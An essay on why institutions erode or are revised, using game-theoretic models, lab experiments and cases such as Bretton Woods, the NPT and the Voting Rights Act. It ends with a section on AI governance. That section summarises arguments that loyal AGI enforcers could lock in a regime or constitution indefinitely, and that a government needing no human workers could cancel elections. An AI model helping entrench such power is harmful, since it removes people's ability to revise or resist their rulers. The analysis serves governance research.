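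Bernhard attributes chronic instability to three mechanisms: external shocks, changes in the line-up of political actors, and a mismatch between how a regime comes about and what would keep it going. German history has examples of all three. Defeat in two world wars was an external shock. The line-up of actors changed quickly as the three parties that did most to write the Weimar constitution fell from 76% of the vote in January 1919 to about 44% in June 1920. There was also a mismatch, because a revolt against the old order created the republic, which then relied on judges and army officers who had served that order.

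The Weimar Republic's short life is poor evidence that it was self-undermining. It survived an attempted coup in 1920 and hyperinflation in 1923 but not the depression that began in 1929, which suggests that it had become more fragile. But the last shock may have been the largest, and there is no obvious scale on which to compare a worthless currency with six million unemployed. The republic may also never have been self-enforcing, because some powerful groups were waiting for a chance to replace it. If so, it can't have been self-undermining, because that would mean narrowing the range of circumstances in which it was self-enforcing.

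### What each account has to show

An explanation based on unnoticed erosion needs evidence that the institution itself changed the quasi-parameter, and that this change left the institution less able to withstand shocks. Genoa provides some evidence that the change had this effect, but less evidence that the institution caused the change.

Calculated reform can have an external cause even though insiders make the decision. Whether it does depends on what changed their calculations. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, the cause is internal, because elite rule produced the inequality that changed the elite's calculations. In South Korea and Taiwan, much of the rulers' fear of revolution came from events in China, so their land reforms had a largely external cause.

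If changing values explain why an institution changes, the institution has to come first, then the change in values, and then the change in the institution. Surveys that compare people by how long they have lived under democracy are good evidence for the first link, from the institution to values. For the second, from values to institutional change, researchers would need to find that values shifted before the rules did, and shifted most among the people who had lived under the old rules longest.

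To test the account based on conflict and side effects, researchers need to compare people who suffered a rule's side effects with people who lived under the same rule but did not. For example, they could compare Americans whose insurers cancelled their policies in 2013 with similar people who kept theirs. If both groups turned against the Affordable Care Act to the same extent, the Republican campaign against the law would be a more likely cause than the cancellations.

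## Do the people inside see the erosion coming?

The valley families kept the peace for eight years because they assumed each year that T, the gain from a surprise raid, would not change. With foresight, they would have behaved very differently. Greif and Laitin's theory assumes some ignorance of this kind, whereas calculated reform requires people to look ahead.

### What happens when everyone knows

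Suppose both families know from the start that every peaceful year adds 0.5 to T. They can work out that once T reaches 8, in the ninth year, both will raid from then on. In the eighth year, a raid brings 7.5, peace brings 3 and there is no future peace to protect, so both families raid then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, as it does for traders who know which round is their last. It reaches back to the first year, when a raid brings 4 and peace still brings 3. Game theorists call this backward induction. The families therefore never get the eight good years they would have had if they hadn't seen the collapse coming.

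The second result needs much more than foresight, because each family must also know what the other knows. If only one family foresees the collapse, it expects its neighbour to raid in the ninth year, so its best plan is to raid in the eighth. Raiding earlier would be a mistake because, measured from the seventh year, an immediate raid is worth 9.33 in total and waiting one more year is worth 9.88.

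| What the families know | Years of peace |
|---|---|
| Neither foresees the collapse | 8 |
| Both foresee it, but each thinks the other doesn't | 7 |
| Both foresee it and know that the other does, but each thinks the other doesn't know this | 6 |
| Both foresee it, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on without end | 0 |

Each extra layer of knowledge costs one year, so it takes eight layers to destroy the peace completely.

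The families must also know the date, or at least a latest possible date. Suppose instead that T stays put, but that each year there is a chance h that something will make peace impossible from the next year on. Future peace then counts for less, and the families keep the peace if

δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

With a δ of 0.7 and a T of 4, peace survives a yearly chance of collapse as high as 52%. So a collapse that will probably come within two years does less harm than one that everybody knows will come in exactly eight. At a T of 6, the families tolerate only a 14% chance.

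Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that only raiding can follow the peace. Suppose there is a chance q that somebody will stop T from rising further, so that peace can continue for good, and that otherwise both families will raid from next year. Keeping the peace this year is then worthwhile if T − 3 is no more than 4.67q. The families must therefore believe that a repair is at least 21% likely when T is 4, and at least 96% likely when T is 7.5. The hope of a repair can sustain an institution early on, but hardly at all near the end. A watchman who lowers T once and then lets it climb again doesn't help much, since he only postpones the date from which the families reason backward.

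### Games with a known last round

Researchers can test the same problem with a prisoner's dilemma whose last round is announced in advance. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play games of either four or eight rounds. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Both players earned 51 points a round if they cooperated and 39 if they both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the hard version.

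Backward induction predicts that players will cheat from the first round in all four games, but many students cooperated. In the table, "trust needed" is how likely the partner must be to cooperate until cheated, rather than always cheat, for it to be worth starting with a policy of cooperating until cheated.

| Game | Trust needed | Opened by cooperating, games 1–15 | Opened by cooperating, games 16–30 | Cooperated in the last round, games 16–30 |
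|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two games in the middle rows require the same trust, but one is twice as long as the other. The difference in opening cooperation between them was not statistically significant. This counts against the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

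In the long easy game, students learned to cooperate more at the start and less at the end. Embrey and colleagues explain this by the spread of a simple plan, which is to cooperate as long as the partner does, then cheat from some chosen round onward. The best reply to someone who will stop cooperating in round five is to stop in round four, just as the clear-sighted family strikes a year before its neighbour. Among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved earlier, but only by about one round for every ten games. When they simulated much longer play, using learning rules estimated from each student's choices, first-round cooperation in this game could stay above 80%. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%.

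Doubt about the other player may partly explain the delay. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps and colleagues showed that uncertainty about a partner's motives or behaviour can make cooperation rational even with a fixed last round. A selfish player may cooperate for a while to keep a possibly loyal partner cooperating. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster, so the payoffs seem to matter more.

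The students had also been through the ending up to 30 times. A society usually goes through the collapse of a given institution only once, so people have much less chance to learn when to get out. Most institutions therefore seem more likely to end somewhat early than to unravel completely. Bank runs are an exception, because depositors lose almost nothing by leaving.

### Overlooking how others will adjust

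Calculated reform requires a different kind of foresight, since people have to predict how everyone else will behave under untried rules. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, argue that voters systematically get this wrong. They asked people to choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a version with taxes that made cooperation the best choice.

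| Your payoff | Both cooperate | You cooperate, the other cheats | You cheat, the other cooperates | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present rules** | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| **Tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on cheating** | 3 | −3 | 2 | −4 |
| **Prize of 3 for a lone cooperator, fine of 3 for a lone cheat** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under the present rules, both players cheat and get 0. The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so both would cooperate and get 3. A player who expects the other to keep cheating thinks the tax would lower their own payoff from 0 to −3, and so votes against it.

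*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) reports a newer experiment, with 1,104 participants, that tested reforms designed to get around this mistake. Participants played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, voted on whether to replace it, and then played five more rounds under the winning rules. Of those offered a tax like the one above, 72.5% voted to keep the old game. The share was 58.3% when the reform combined the tax with a prize and a fine, and 30% when it had only a prize and a fine. The last reform appeals even to pessimists because, as in the table, a lone cooperator still does better than under the old rules. If everyone cooperates, nobody has to pay the prize.

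The beliefs that participants reported mostly fit this explanation. Those who doubted that others would cooperate after the reform were more likely to oppose it, and many opponents were also too optimistic about the existing game. Participants voted again after the second set of rounds, and with this experience, opposition to both tax reforms fell. This is encouraging for reforms that a government can try out first, though constitutions rarely have a trial period.

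These results make strategic stability hard to recognize from the outside, because a society may fail to reform either because its members look far ahead or because they don't. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), voters who look further ahead keep a larger set of voting rules, for the same reason that the patient elite kept absolutism. The laboratory voters, however, kept a bad rule because they foresaw too little. Poor foresight can also set off change, as it may have done when Soviet leaders misjudged the people they were about to empower.

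Foresight can preserve a voting rule but destroy the valley's peace. A voter who fears where the next step will lead can block it, which keeps the old rule in place. In the valley, no family can keep the peace alone, so one that fears the future can only strike first.

People look ahead when the consequence is simple and close. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Political Economy of Public Debt*, gave laboratory committees money to divide over two periods and let them borrow in the first. The committees borrowed less when a costly emergency was more likely in the second period and when a proposal needed more votes to pass. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that the players were forward-looking. But the players had only one future period to consider, and they had chosen the amount of debt themselves.

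Choosing an institution after trying it is harder than this suggests. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) had people play two simple games six times each and then choose which to play again. Adding a single stable outcome to a basic game raised cooperation from 49% to 94%, but only 43% of those offered this version preferred it. Raising the total payoffs instead barely changed cooperation, but 86% preferred that version. Zhong and colleagues suggest that groups that begin by choosing higher payoffs may get stuck there. This is only tentative evidence, because the 301 participants were spread over 12 pairs of games, about 25 to a pair. Still, people evidently did not choose institutions for how well they sustained cooperation.

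### A warning about the dollar

Sometimes an expert sees the problem and says so publicly. Under the Bretton Woods monetary system, agreed in 1944, other countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to give foreign central banks an ounce of gold for every $35. As trade grew, countries needed more reserves. Gold production couldn't keep up, so central banks held more and more dollars. In October 1959 the economist Robert Triffin told a committee of the US Congress that the system could not last. If the United States kept supplying dollars, its promise of gold would become less believable, and if it stopped, the world would run short of reserves.

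The Bretton Woods system was a self-undermining institution with an unusually visible quasi-parameter, since anyone could compare America's gold with the dollars that foreigners held. In response, the United States and seven European countries pooled gold from 1961 to hold down its market price. In 1967 West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for gold. Governments also created a new reserve asset, the special drawing right, which the International Monetary Fund first issued in 1970. France, however, exchanged dollars for gold and left the pool in 1967, and the pool collapsed in March 1968. In August 1971, when the United States had about $10 billion in gold and foreign central banks held far more than that in dollars, President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

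The arrangement lasted almost twelve years after Triffin's warning because nobody knew when it would collapse, the biggest holders of dollars would have hurt themselves by starting a run, and there was always another repair to hope for. A larger repair, such as raising the official price of gold, would have rewarded France and the gold-mining countries at the expense of countries that had loyally kept their dollars.

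The case is ambiguous, because American spending on the Vietnam War and rising inflation added to the strain, and Triffin's diagnosis had serious critics. In 1966 Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant argued that the United States was acting as the world's banker and that its deficits were mostly harmless. A finance minister in the 1960s would have had trouble knowing whom to believe. People also remember Triffin partly because the collapse came, and they are less likely to remember those who predicted collapses that never happened.

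### Where each account fits

Erosion is most likely to go unnoticed when the changing feature is hard to observe and many people contribute to it. No merchant in a medieval town could see how anonymous trade across Europe was becoming, and one who guessed could hardly have slowed the change. Even perfect foresight may change little when thousands of people are involved. The rich investors, for example, each add to the inequality that threatens them all.

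Calculated reform is a better explanation when there are few players, they can see what is changing, and the consequences come soon enough to matter to them. Such players can bargain over a repair. They can also follow each other's reasoning, which makes unravelling a greater danger if they stop believing that a repair will come. But visibility alone isn't enough, since the laboratory voters could see every payoff and still misjudged what others would do.

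Long delays make the two accounts hard to tell apart. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.7, a loss of 1 that is eight years away counts for less than 0.06 today. A family could therefore foresee what would happen to the valley and still refuse to pay for a watchman. It would behave just as if it hadn't noticed the erosion, so a historian would need its letters or the minutes of its meetings to know whether it had.

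The other accounts require less foresight and can apply whether or not anyone sees the larger change coming. Parents can pass on values without knowing how those values will affect the constitution. A driver whose car won't start can complain to Congress without a theory of institutions, although somebody still has to organise the complaints.

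## Can a rule be written to bring about its own revision?

Triffin's warning gave governments a reason to redesign the link between the dollar and gold, but nothing obliged them to do it by a set date. Other agreements contain such an obligation. Their negotiators expect circumstances to change in ways they can't predict, so they include an expiry date, a review or another clause that reopens the arrangement.

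A built-in revision comes up while people are still complying, under a procedure they agreed on beforehand, whereas an eroding institution changes after complying has stopped being people's best choice, on a date nobody picked. An institution can have a built-in revision and still erode. Genoa replaced its podestà every year, but this did nothing to stop the clans from arming.

An expiry date can unravel cooperation by creating a known last round. A five-year peace in the valley could still survive its final year if the families thought renewal likely enough, just as the hope of a repair could sustain it.

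### What happens if nobody acts

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The arrangement ends on a set date unless its members renew it | It ends |
| Scheduled review | Members must meet on a set date to consider changes | It continues |
| Amendment rule | A set number of members can change the terms | It continues |
| Exit clause | A member can leave, usually after giving notice | It continues |
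| Interim agreement | Temporary terms apply while members negotiate permanent ones | Depends on its wording |

The last column can determine whether a law survives. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 51 votes to act. Forty members want to keep a law, 25 want to end it, and 35 don't care enough to vote either way. The law lapses if it has an expiry date, because its supporters have only 40 votes to renew it, but it survives if it has a scheduled review, because its opponents have only 25 votes to repeal it.

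In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. By then, according to his mortality tables, most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. James Madison replied that people would fight over each replacement, and that property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

### Voting rules that survive their own procedure

People can sometimes use a voting rule to change that same rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which rules would survive this. In their model, a rule is a number s, and a proposal for change passes if at least s people vote for it. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s people prefer the alternative.

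When people choose the rule, they don't yet know what the next proposal will be, only how likely they are to support it. Each person wants the rule most likely to produce the result they want. In one example, six eager people each have a 99% chance of supporting a proposal, and four cautious people each have a 1% chance.

An eager person's favourite rule is 4. If exactly three people support a proposal, they are almost certainly three of the six eager ones, so any particular eager person has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four people support it, the chance is about two thirds, so the eager person would want it to pass. By the same reasoning, each cautious person's favourite rule is 8.

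| Votes needed for change | Who wants a different rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Everyone wants a higher number | They raise it |
| 4 | The four cautious people want a higher number | They have enough votes to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six eager people want 4 | They have enough votes to lower it |
| 7 | The eager want a lower number and the cautious want 8 | Neither group has 7 votes, so it stays |
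| 8 | The six eager people want a lower number | They don't have 8 votes, so it stays |
| 9 or 10 | Everyone wants a lower number | They lower it |

Simple majority rule, which needs six votes here, is therefore unstable. But the eager people would be unwise to replace it with their favourite, a rule of 4, because the four cautious people could then raise the number to 8, and the eager would lack the votes to lower it again. Barberà and Jackson's test compares rules two at a time, so it leaves out this second step. Eager people who looked ahead might keep majority rule, which would be a case of strategic stability.

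If everyone is equally likely to want change, whether that likelihood is high or low, majority rule is self-stable, because each person is more likely to be in the larger group however a future vote splits. If there are three kinds of people, who differ in how likely they are to want change, there may be no self-stable rule. In Barberà and Jackson's smallest example, three people prefer a rule that requires 2 votes for change, one prefers 3 votes and one prefers 4. If the rule requires 2 votes, the last two people can raise it to 3, and the other three can then lower it back to 2.

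A society can prevent this by making the voting rule harder to change than ordinary laws. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds requirement is often enough, but it fails in a society of 11 eager and 5 cautious people, because the eager ones make up more than two thirds.

The higher barrier is also useless if people can get around it. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters chose to lower it to 55%, a share too small to pass a school bond under either rule.

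Self-stability depends on the society as well as the rule. If one of the four cautious people in the first example became eager, the eager group would have seven votes and could overturn a rule of 7. So if decisions made under that rule gradually made people more eager for change, the rule would undermine itself.

### Safeguards that slow change

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's 2020 essay also considers how to design institutions to be more stable. In a model like theirs, a safeguard that slows later changes can make the first change more likely. In the kingdom, an elite with a β of 0.8 refused a limited monarchy because the middle class would move to democracy a year later. Suppose the new constitution blocks that move for n years. The elite then gets 8 a year for n years and 2 a year afterwards, an average of

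8 − 6βⁿ.

With a three-year delay, this is 4.93, just below the 5 that absolutism yields. A four-year delay raises it to 5.54, so the elite reforms.

The delay has to bind the middle class, which will be in charge by then. If the middle class can cancel it by an ordinary vote, as California's voters could change their bond rule, the elite has no reason to rely on it. Norway's constitution has a delay that is harder to avoid, because one parliament must propose an amendment and the next elected parliament must approve it by a two-thirds majority.

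### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions have an amendment rule and no expiry date, but they don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half last more than 19 years, the term Jefferson proposed. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789.

Wars and other crises often end constitutions, but Elkins and colleagues find that three features help them survive. The first is flexibility, because people who can amend a constitution have less need to replace it. The second is involving many groups in adopting the constitution, which gives more people a reason to defend it. The third is detail, because a longer text settles more disputes in advance, although more of it can become outdated.

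Norway's constitution of 1814 fits this pattern. The Local, a news site, reports that Norwegians had amended it 316 times, in 67 different years, by around its bicentenary. The US constitution, which is even older, is the great exception, because a small group wrote it, it is short, and it is very hard to amend.

Norway's amendments aren't enough to show that flexibility made its constitution last, since an older constitution has had more time to collect amendments. Comparing amendment procedures avoids this problem, but countries whose main groups trust one another may be both more willing to adopt an easy procedure and less likely to discard their constitution. An easy procedure can also help ambitious leaders remove limits on their own power. Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions in the 2007 version of their paper.

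### Why most treaties have an end date

Governments are much more willing to put end dates in treaties. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines a random sample of 234 treaties from 1925 to 2004, drawn from four subject areas in the United Nations' register. Koremenos reports that most have a fixed term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that 96% of the sample has some kind of flexibility.

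Koremenos's main explanation is uncertainty. Suppose a government thinks a treaty is equally likely to bring it a gain of 2 a year or a loss of 3 a year. Over 20 years, a treaty it can't leave has an expected value of −10, so the government refuses to sign. If the treaty lasts five years and the government can then choose whether to renew, it stands to gain 40 or lose 15. The expected value is now 12.5, so the government signs.

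This works only if five years are long enough to learn which kind of treaty it is. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos's formal model of this learning, shows that a limited term is less useful when results depend heavily on things other than the treaty. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing treaties and organisations also significantly influence the term governments choose.

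Fixed durations may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without a fixed duration took twice as long to negotiate. Governments have more reason to hold out for a better deal if it will bind them indefinitely. But the difference may also arise because some subjects lead to both long talks and open-ended treaties.

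The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota, shows how repeated renegotiation can work. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow much more coffee. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the two sides could agree only because the quotas were temporary. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

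Koremenos compares the eventual end of the coffee agreements to a patient leaving hospital with a healed leg. The United States had joined mainly to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, and this danger had passed. But coffee prices fell by about half after the quotas ended in 1989, so many growers would not have considered their own problems solved.

An expiry date can also do harm if the replacement is late. When START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2009, the United States went more than a year without being able to inspect Russian nuclear bases.

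In a treaty with more than two members, an exit clause lets one member leave without ending the treaty for the rest. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a study that found exit clauses in 60% of 142 treaties. Most require notice, commonly six or twelve months, but no explanation. If leaving is too easy, governments will leave whenever complying becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in the treaty. But governments may refuse to sign a treaty that is too hard to leave, or stay in it and break the rules.

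The Paris climate agreement allowed countries to leave, but only after a delay. No country could give notice for the first three years, and leaving took another year after that. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal did not take effect until November 2020, and the country rejoined under his successor 107 days later. By Trump's second term, the three-year ban had expired and only the one-year notice remained.

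### Intelsat

A review clause works only if somebody still has the power and a reason to use it when the review date comes, and the arrangement may have changed both. In James Mahoney's description, quoted by Ferrara, an institution can empower one group, which uses its power to expand the institution, which empowers the group further. But an arrangement can also strengthen the people who want to revise it, as happened with Intelsat, the satellite organisation that some writers now propose as a model for AI.

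Eleven governments signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964, when the United States was far ahead of the other members in satellite technology. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created, managed the system and started with 61% of the investment and the votes. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% between them, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share therefore couldn't fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%.

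European governments accepted this because it was temporary, and they expected to know more about satellites in a few years. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference of all the members. By the time the conference met in Washington that February, Intelsat had more than 60 members. Each had one vote at the conference, whereas votes on the interim committee depended on investment.

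The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. They capped any member's share of the votes on the new board at 40% and created an assembly in which each government had one vote. An international staff had taken over management from Comsat by 1979. The agreements lasted until 2001, when the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

The United States could have tried to stall, because the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them. But the system needed foreign ground stations and customers, and European governments were developing satellites of their own. The members that had accepted the worst terms in 1964 were now better able to go elsewhere, partly because of what they had learned as members.

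### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed that it last indefinitely. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco describes how America's European allies objected because they feared for their security and nuclear industries. Italy's representative compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy wanted a renewable term with an easy way out at the end, but the Soviets rejected the easy exit.

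The compromise was to hold a conference after 25 years, where members would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of letting it end.

By 1995 the governments that had demanded the time limit no longer wanted to use it. The United States had given its allies military assistance and nuclear guarantees, and many Europeans had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They complained that the nuclear powers had done too little of the disarmament the treaty required, and they wanted to keep some way to press them.

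One proposal would have extended the treaty for a series of fixed periods, with a vote needed to begin each new one. Another would have started each new period automatically unless a majority voted to stop. A third would have attached conditions to the extension.

The Non-Aligned Movement had enough members to affect the outcome, but it did not stay united. South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, supported indefinite extension. More than 100 countries sponsored the proposal, which the conference adopted without a vote in May 1995. In return, the critics got a statement of disarmament goals, more thorough reviews every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

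The extension took away the critics' strongest leverage. The five-yearly reviews continue, but the treaty stays in force whatever their outcome, and the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. A vote at the start of every new period would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers, but it would also have put the ban on spreading nuclear weapons at risk each time. Many countries without such weapons preferred to make the treaty permanent for that reason.

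### The Voting Rights Act

In the United States, laws that expire unless legislators renew them are called sunset laws. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, scheduling state agencies for abolition unless the legislature voted to keep them. An important earlier example is the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress limited this requirement to five years because it was a major intrusion on the states' powers.

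Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's preclearance requirement in 1970 for five years, in 1975 for seven, and in 1982 and 2006 for 25 years each. The Act had changed who was voting. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black people who were registered to vote rose from about 7% before the Act to about 60% in 1967, and southern politicians increasingly needed their votes. Most southern senators voted against the Act in 1965, but the Senate renewed the requirement by 98 to 0 in 2006.

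Congress used the early reviews to expand the law as well as renew it. In 1975, for example, it extended the law to places that had held elections only in English despite having large minorities who spoke another language. This resembles the process Mahoney describes, since people who had gained from the law helped to expand it.

But the formula for deciding which places needed approval still relied on registration and turnout figures from 1972 or earlier. Updating it would have released some states and brought in others, which could have split the coalition behind the law. In 2006 Congress renewed the requirement until 2031 without changing the formula. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013, by five votes to four, because it did not reflect current conditions. Without a formula, the approval requirement applied almost nowhere, and Congress has not agreed on a new one.

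## Would arrangements made during an AI transition last or give way?

Congress has not replaced the Voting Rights Act's formula, but it still could if enough members agreed on a new one. Some researchers think advanced AI could take away even this ability to revise institutions. They expect developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people, and argue that the institutions in force around that time could last extremely long. Greif and Laitin's theory gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least early on, because an arrangement for governing AI might change the conditions it depends on.

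### How AI could make an institution permanent

Past rulers died, their heirs had ideas of their own, and their soldiers sometimes refused orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove such limits. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to AGI.)

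MacAskill imagines a hegemon, a country or alliance that dominates the world militarily, which wants to keep a particular constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give this AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could run the country directly, or the hegemon could build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal ones.
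3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the daily work have kept their goals as they learn.

MacAskill suggests that the last step would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries without a common ruler could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

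In Greif and Laitin's terms, which MacAskill doesn't use, this removes the problem of motivating the enforcers. Genoa had to pay its podestà at the end of his term so that he would stay neutral. An AGI whose only goal is to enforce the rules needs no pay and has no clan to favour.

Ageing would no longer remove rulers either. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. AGI might also greatly extend human lifespans, so the people in power when it arrived could stay in power.

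Values have changed over time partly because children don't fully share their parents' values. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AIs, and their makers could choose the AIs' values. Parents might be able to choose their children's values too. Citizens designed to approve of a regime would never rebel, so the regime wouldn't need to watch them. People might also alter themselves, for example by making their religious faith impossible to doubt.

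MacAskill expects fewer outside shocks as well. Better forecasting would prevent many disasters and mistakes, and a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few disruptive inventions. A hegemon would have no strong rivals. Even without a hegemon, several powers could indefinitely keep what they had if defence became much easier than attack.

A regime wouldn't need all of these advantages at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. But if it halves the risk each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it has an 81% chance of surviving forever.

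MacAskill thinks this is likely enough to matter, though he isn't confident that any of it will happen. The argument is most convincing when applied to a hegemon that already controls obedient AGI. It depends on developers being able to give an AGI a precise goal that survives years of learning, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Permanent rules may also stop working well. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend that countries in an international AGI project have fixed shares of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain votes by creating digital citizens. They concede that these shares could end up badly out of proportion to population. If an ordinary institution had such a rule, people might stop supporting it and eventually stop complying. If loyal machines enforced the rule, it could remain fully in force even as it became less suitable.

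### What an early arrangement would depend on

The first arrangements for governing AI wouldn't have machine enforcers like these. A licensing system or an agreement between companies would last only as long as people had reasons to comply, and its own success could change those reasons. The table lists four conditions such an arrangement would probably need. The effects listed are inferences from the general theory, not claims by Finnveden, MacAskill or their colleagues.

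| Condition | How success could weaken it | How success could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| **Few leading developers** | Leaders that slow down are easier to catch, and safe, profitable AI attracts investors | Newcomers can't afford to meet the safety rules |
| **A known lead** | Companies that delay releases reveal less about their best models | Inspectors see the unreleased models |
| **Regulators who can judge the systems** | Years without an accident make inspection look like a waste of money | Inspectors gain experience and better tools |
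| **A need for human labour and consent** | People trust AI enough to let it replace workers, soldiers and police | People use their bargaining power early to win rights that are hard to remove |

The theory can't predict which column will prevail in each row, or how quickly, but it does suggest that outsiders might see no change for some time. For example, a regulator who could once detect nine in ten dangerous systems and now detects six in ten may still deter every company from building one.

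The last condition matters most to the argument about lock-in. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first AGI project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other power without bloodshed. Until now, governments have had to bargain with people who could strike, riot or refuse to serve. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this kind of threat won poorer people the vote. A government that needed no human workers or soldiers could cancel elections at much less risk. A licensing system that had made AI safe enough to take over those jobs would have helped make this possible, just as the village lender's credit helped the farmer save enough to default.

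Allies could lose their bargaining power in a similar way. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States relies on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands for essential parts of the chip supply chain, but that this could change if it built its own industry or came to own enough chips. So it seems that an agreement guaranteeing the United States a steady supply of chips would gradually use up the leverage that had persuaded it to sign.

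When an arrangement gives way, something worse and more durable may also replace it. Suppose a licensing system fails because one company has become too powerful to need a licence. That company, or a government that seizes it, might then be able to carry out MacAskill's four steps.

### A pact to limit the pace

A pact among a few leading developers could both strengthen and weaken its own chances of survival. The idea has a good deal of support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone and that the tools for pacing the whole field don't yet exist. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that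 the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But a few days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

Suppose a few companies did agree on a limit. Each earns 3 a quarter while they all keep to it, and 1 a quarter if they all race. A company that secretly races while the others hold back earns T that quarter. The others find out with probability d, and if they do, everyone races from then on. With a δ of 0.9 a quarter, losing 2 in every later quarter costs the equivalent of 18 today. Each company therefore keeps to the pact as long as

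T − 3 ≤ 18d.

If T starts at 5 and d at 25%, the pact can survive any prize up to 7.5. But restraint could raise the prize, because researchers keep having ideas and chips keep getting cheaper, and a company that breaks the limit could use all the accumulated advances. In the table, T rises by 0.5 a quarter. In the third column, inspectors never improve, so d stays at 25%. In the fourth, d rises by five percentage points a quarter until it reaches 75%, as inspectors learn where companies might hide work and what normal computer use looks like. As in the valley, the companies assume each quarter that T and d will stay at their present levels.

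| Quarters so far | Prize for breaking the pact (T) | Largest prize it survives if inspection stays the same | Largest prize it survives if inspection improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
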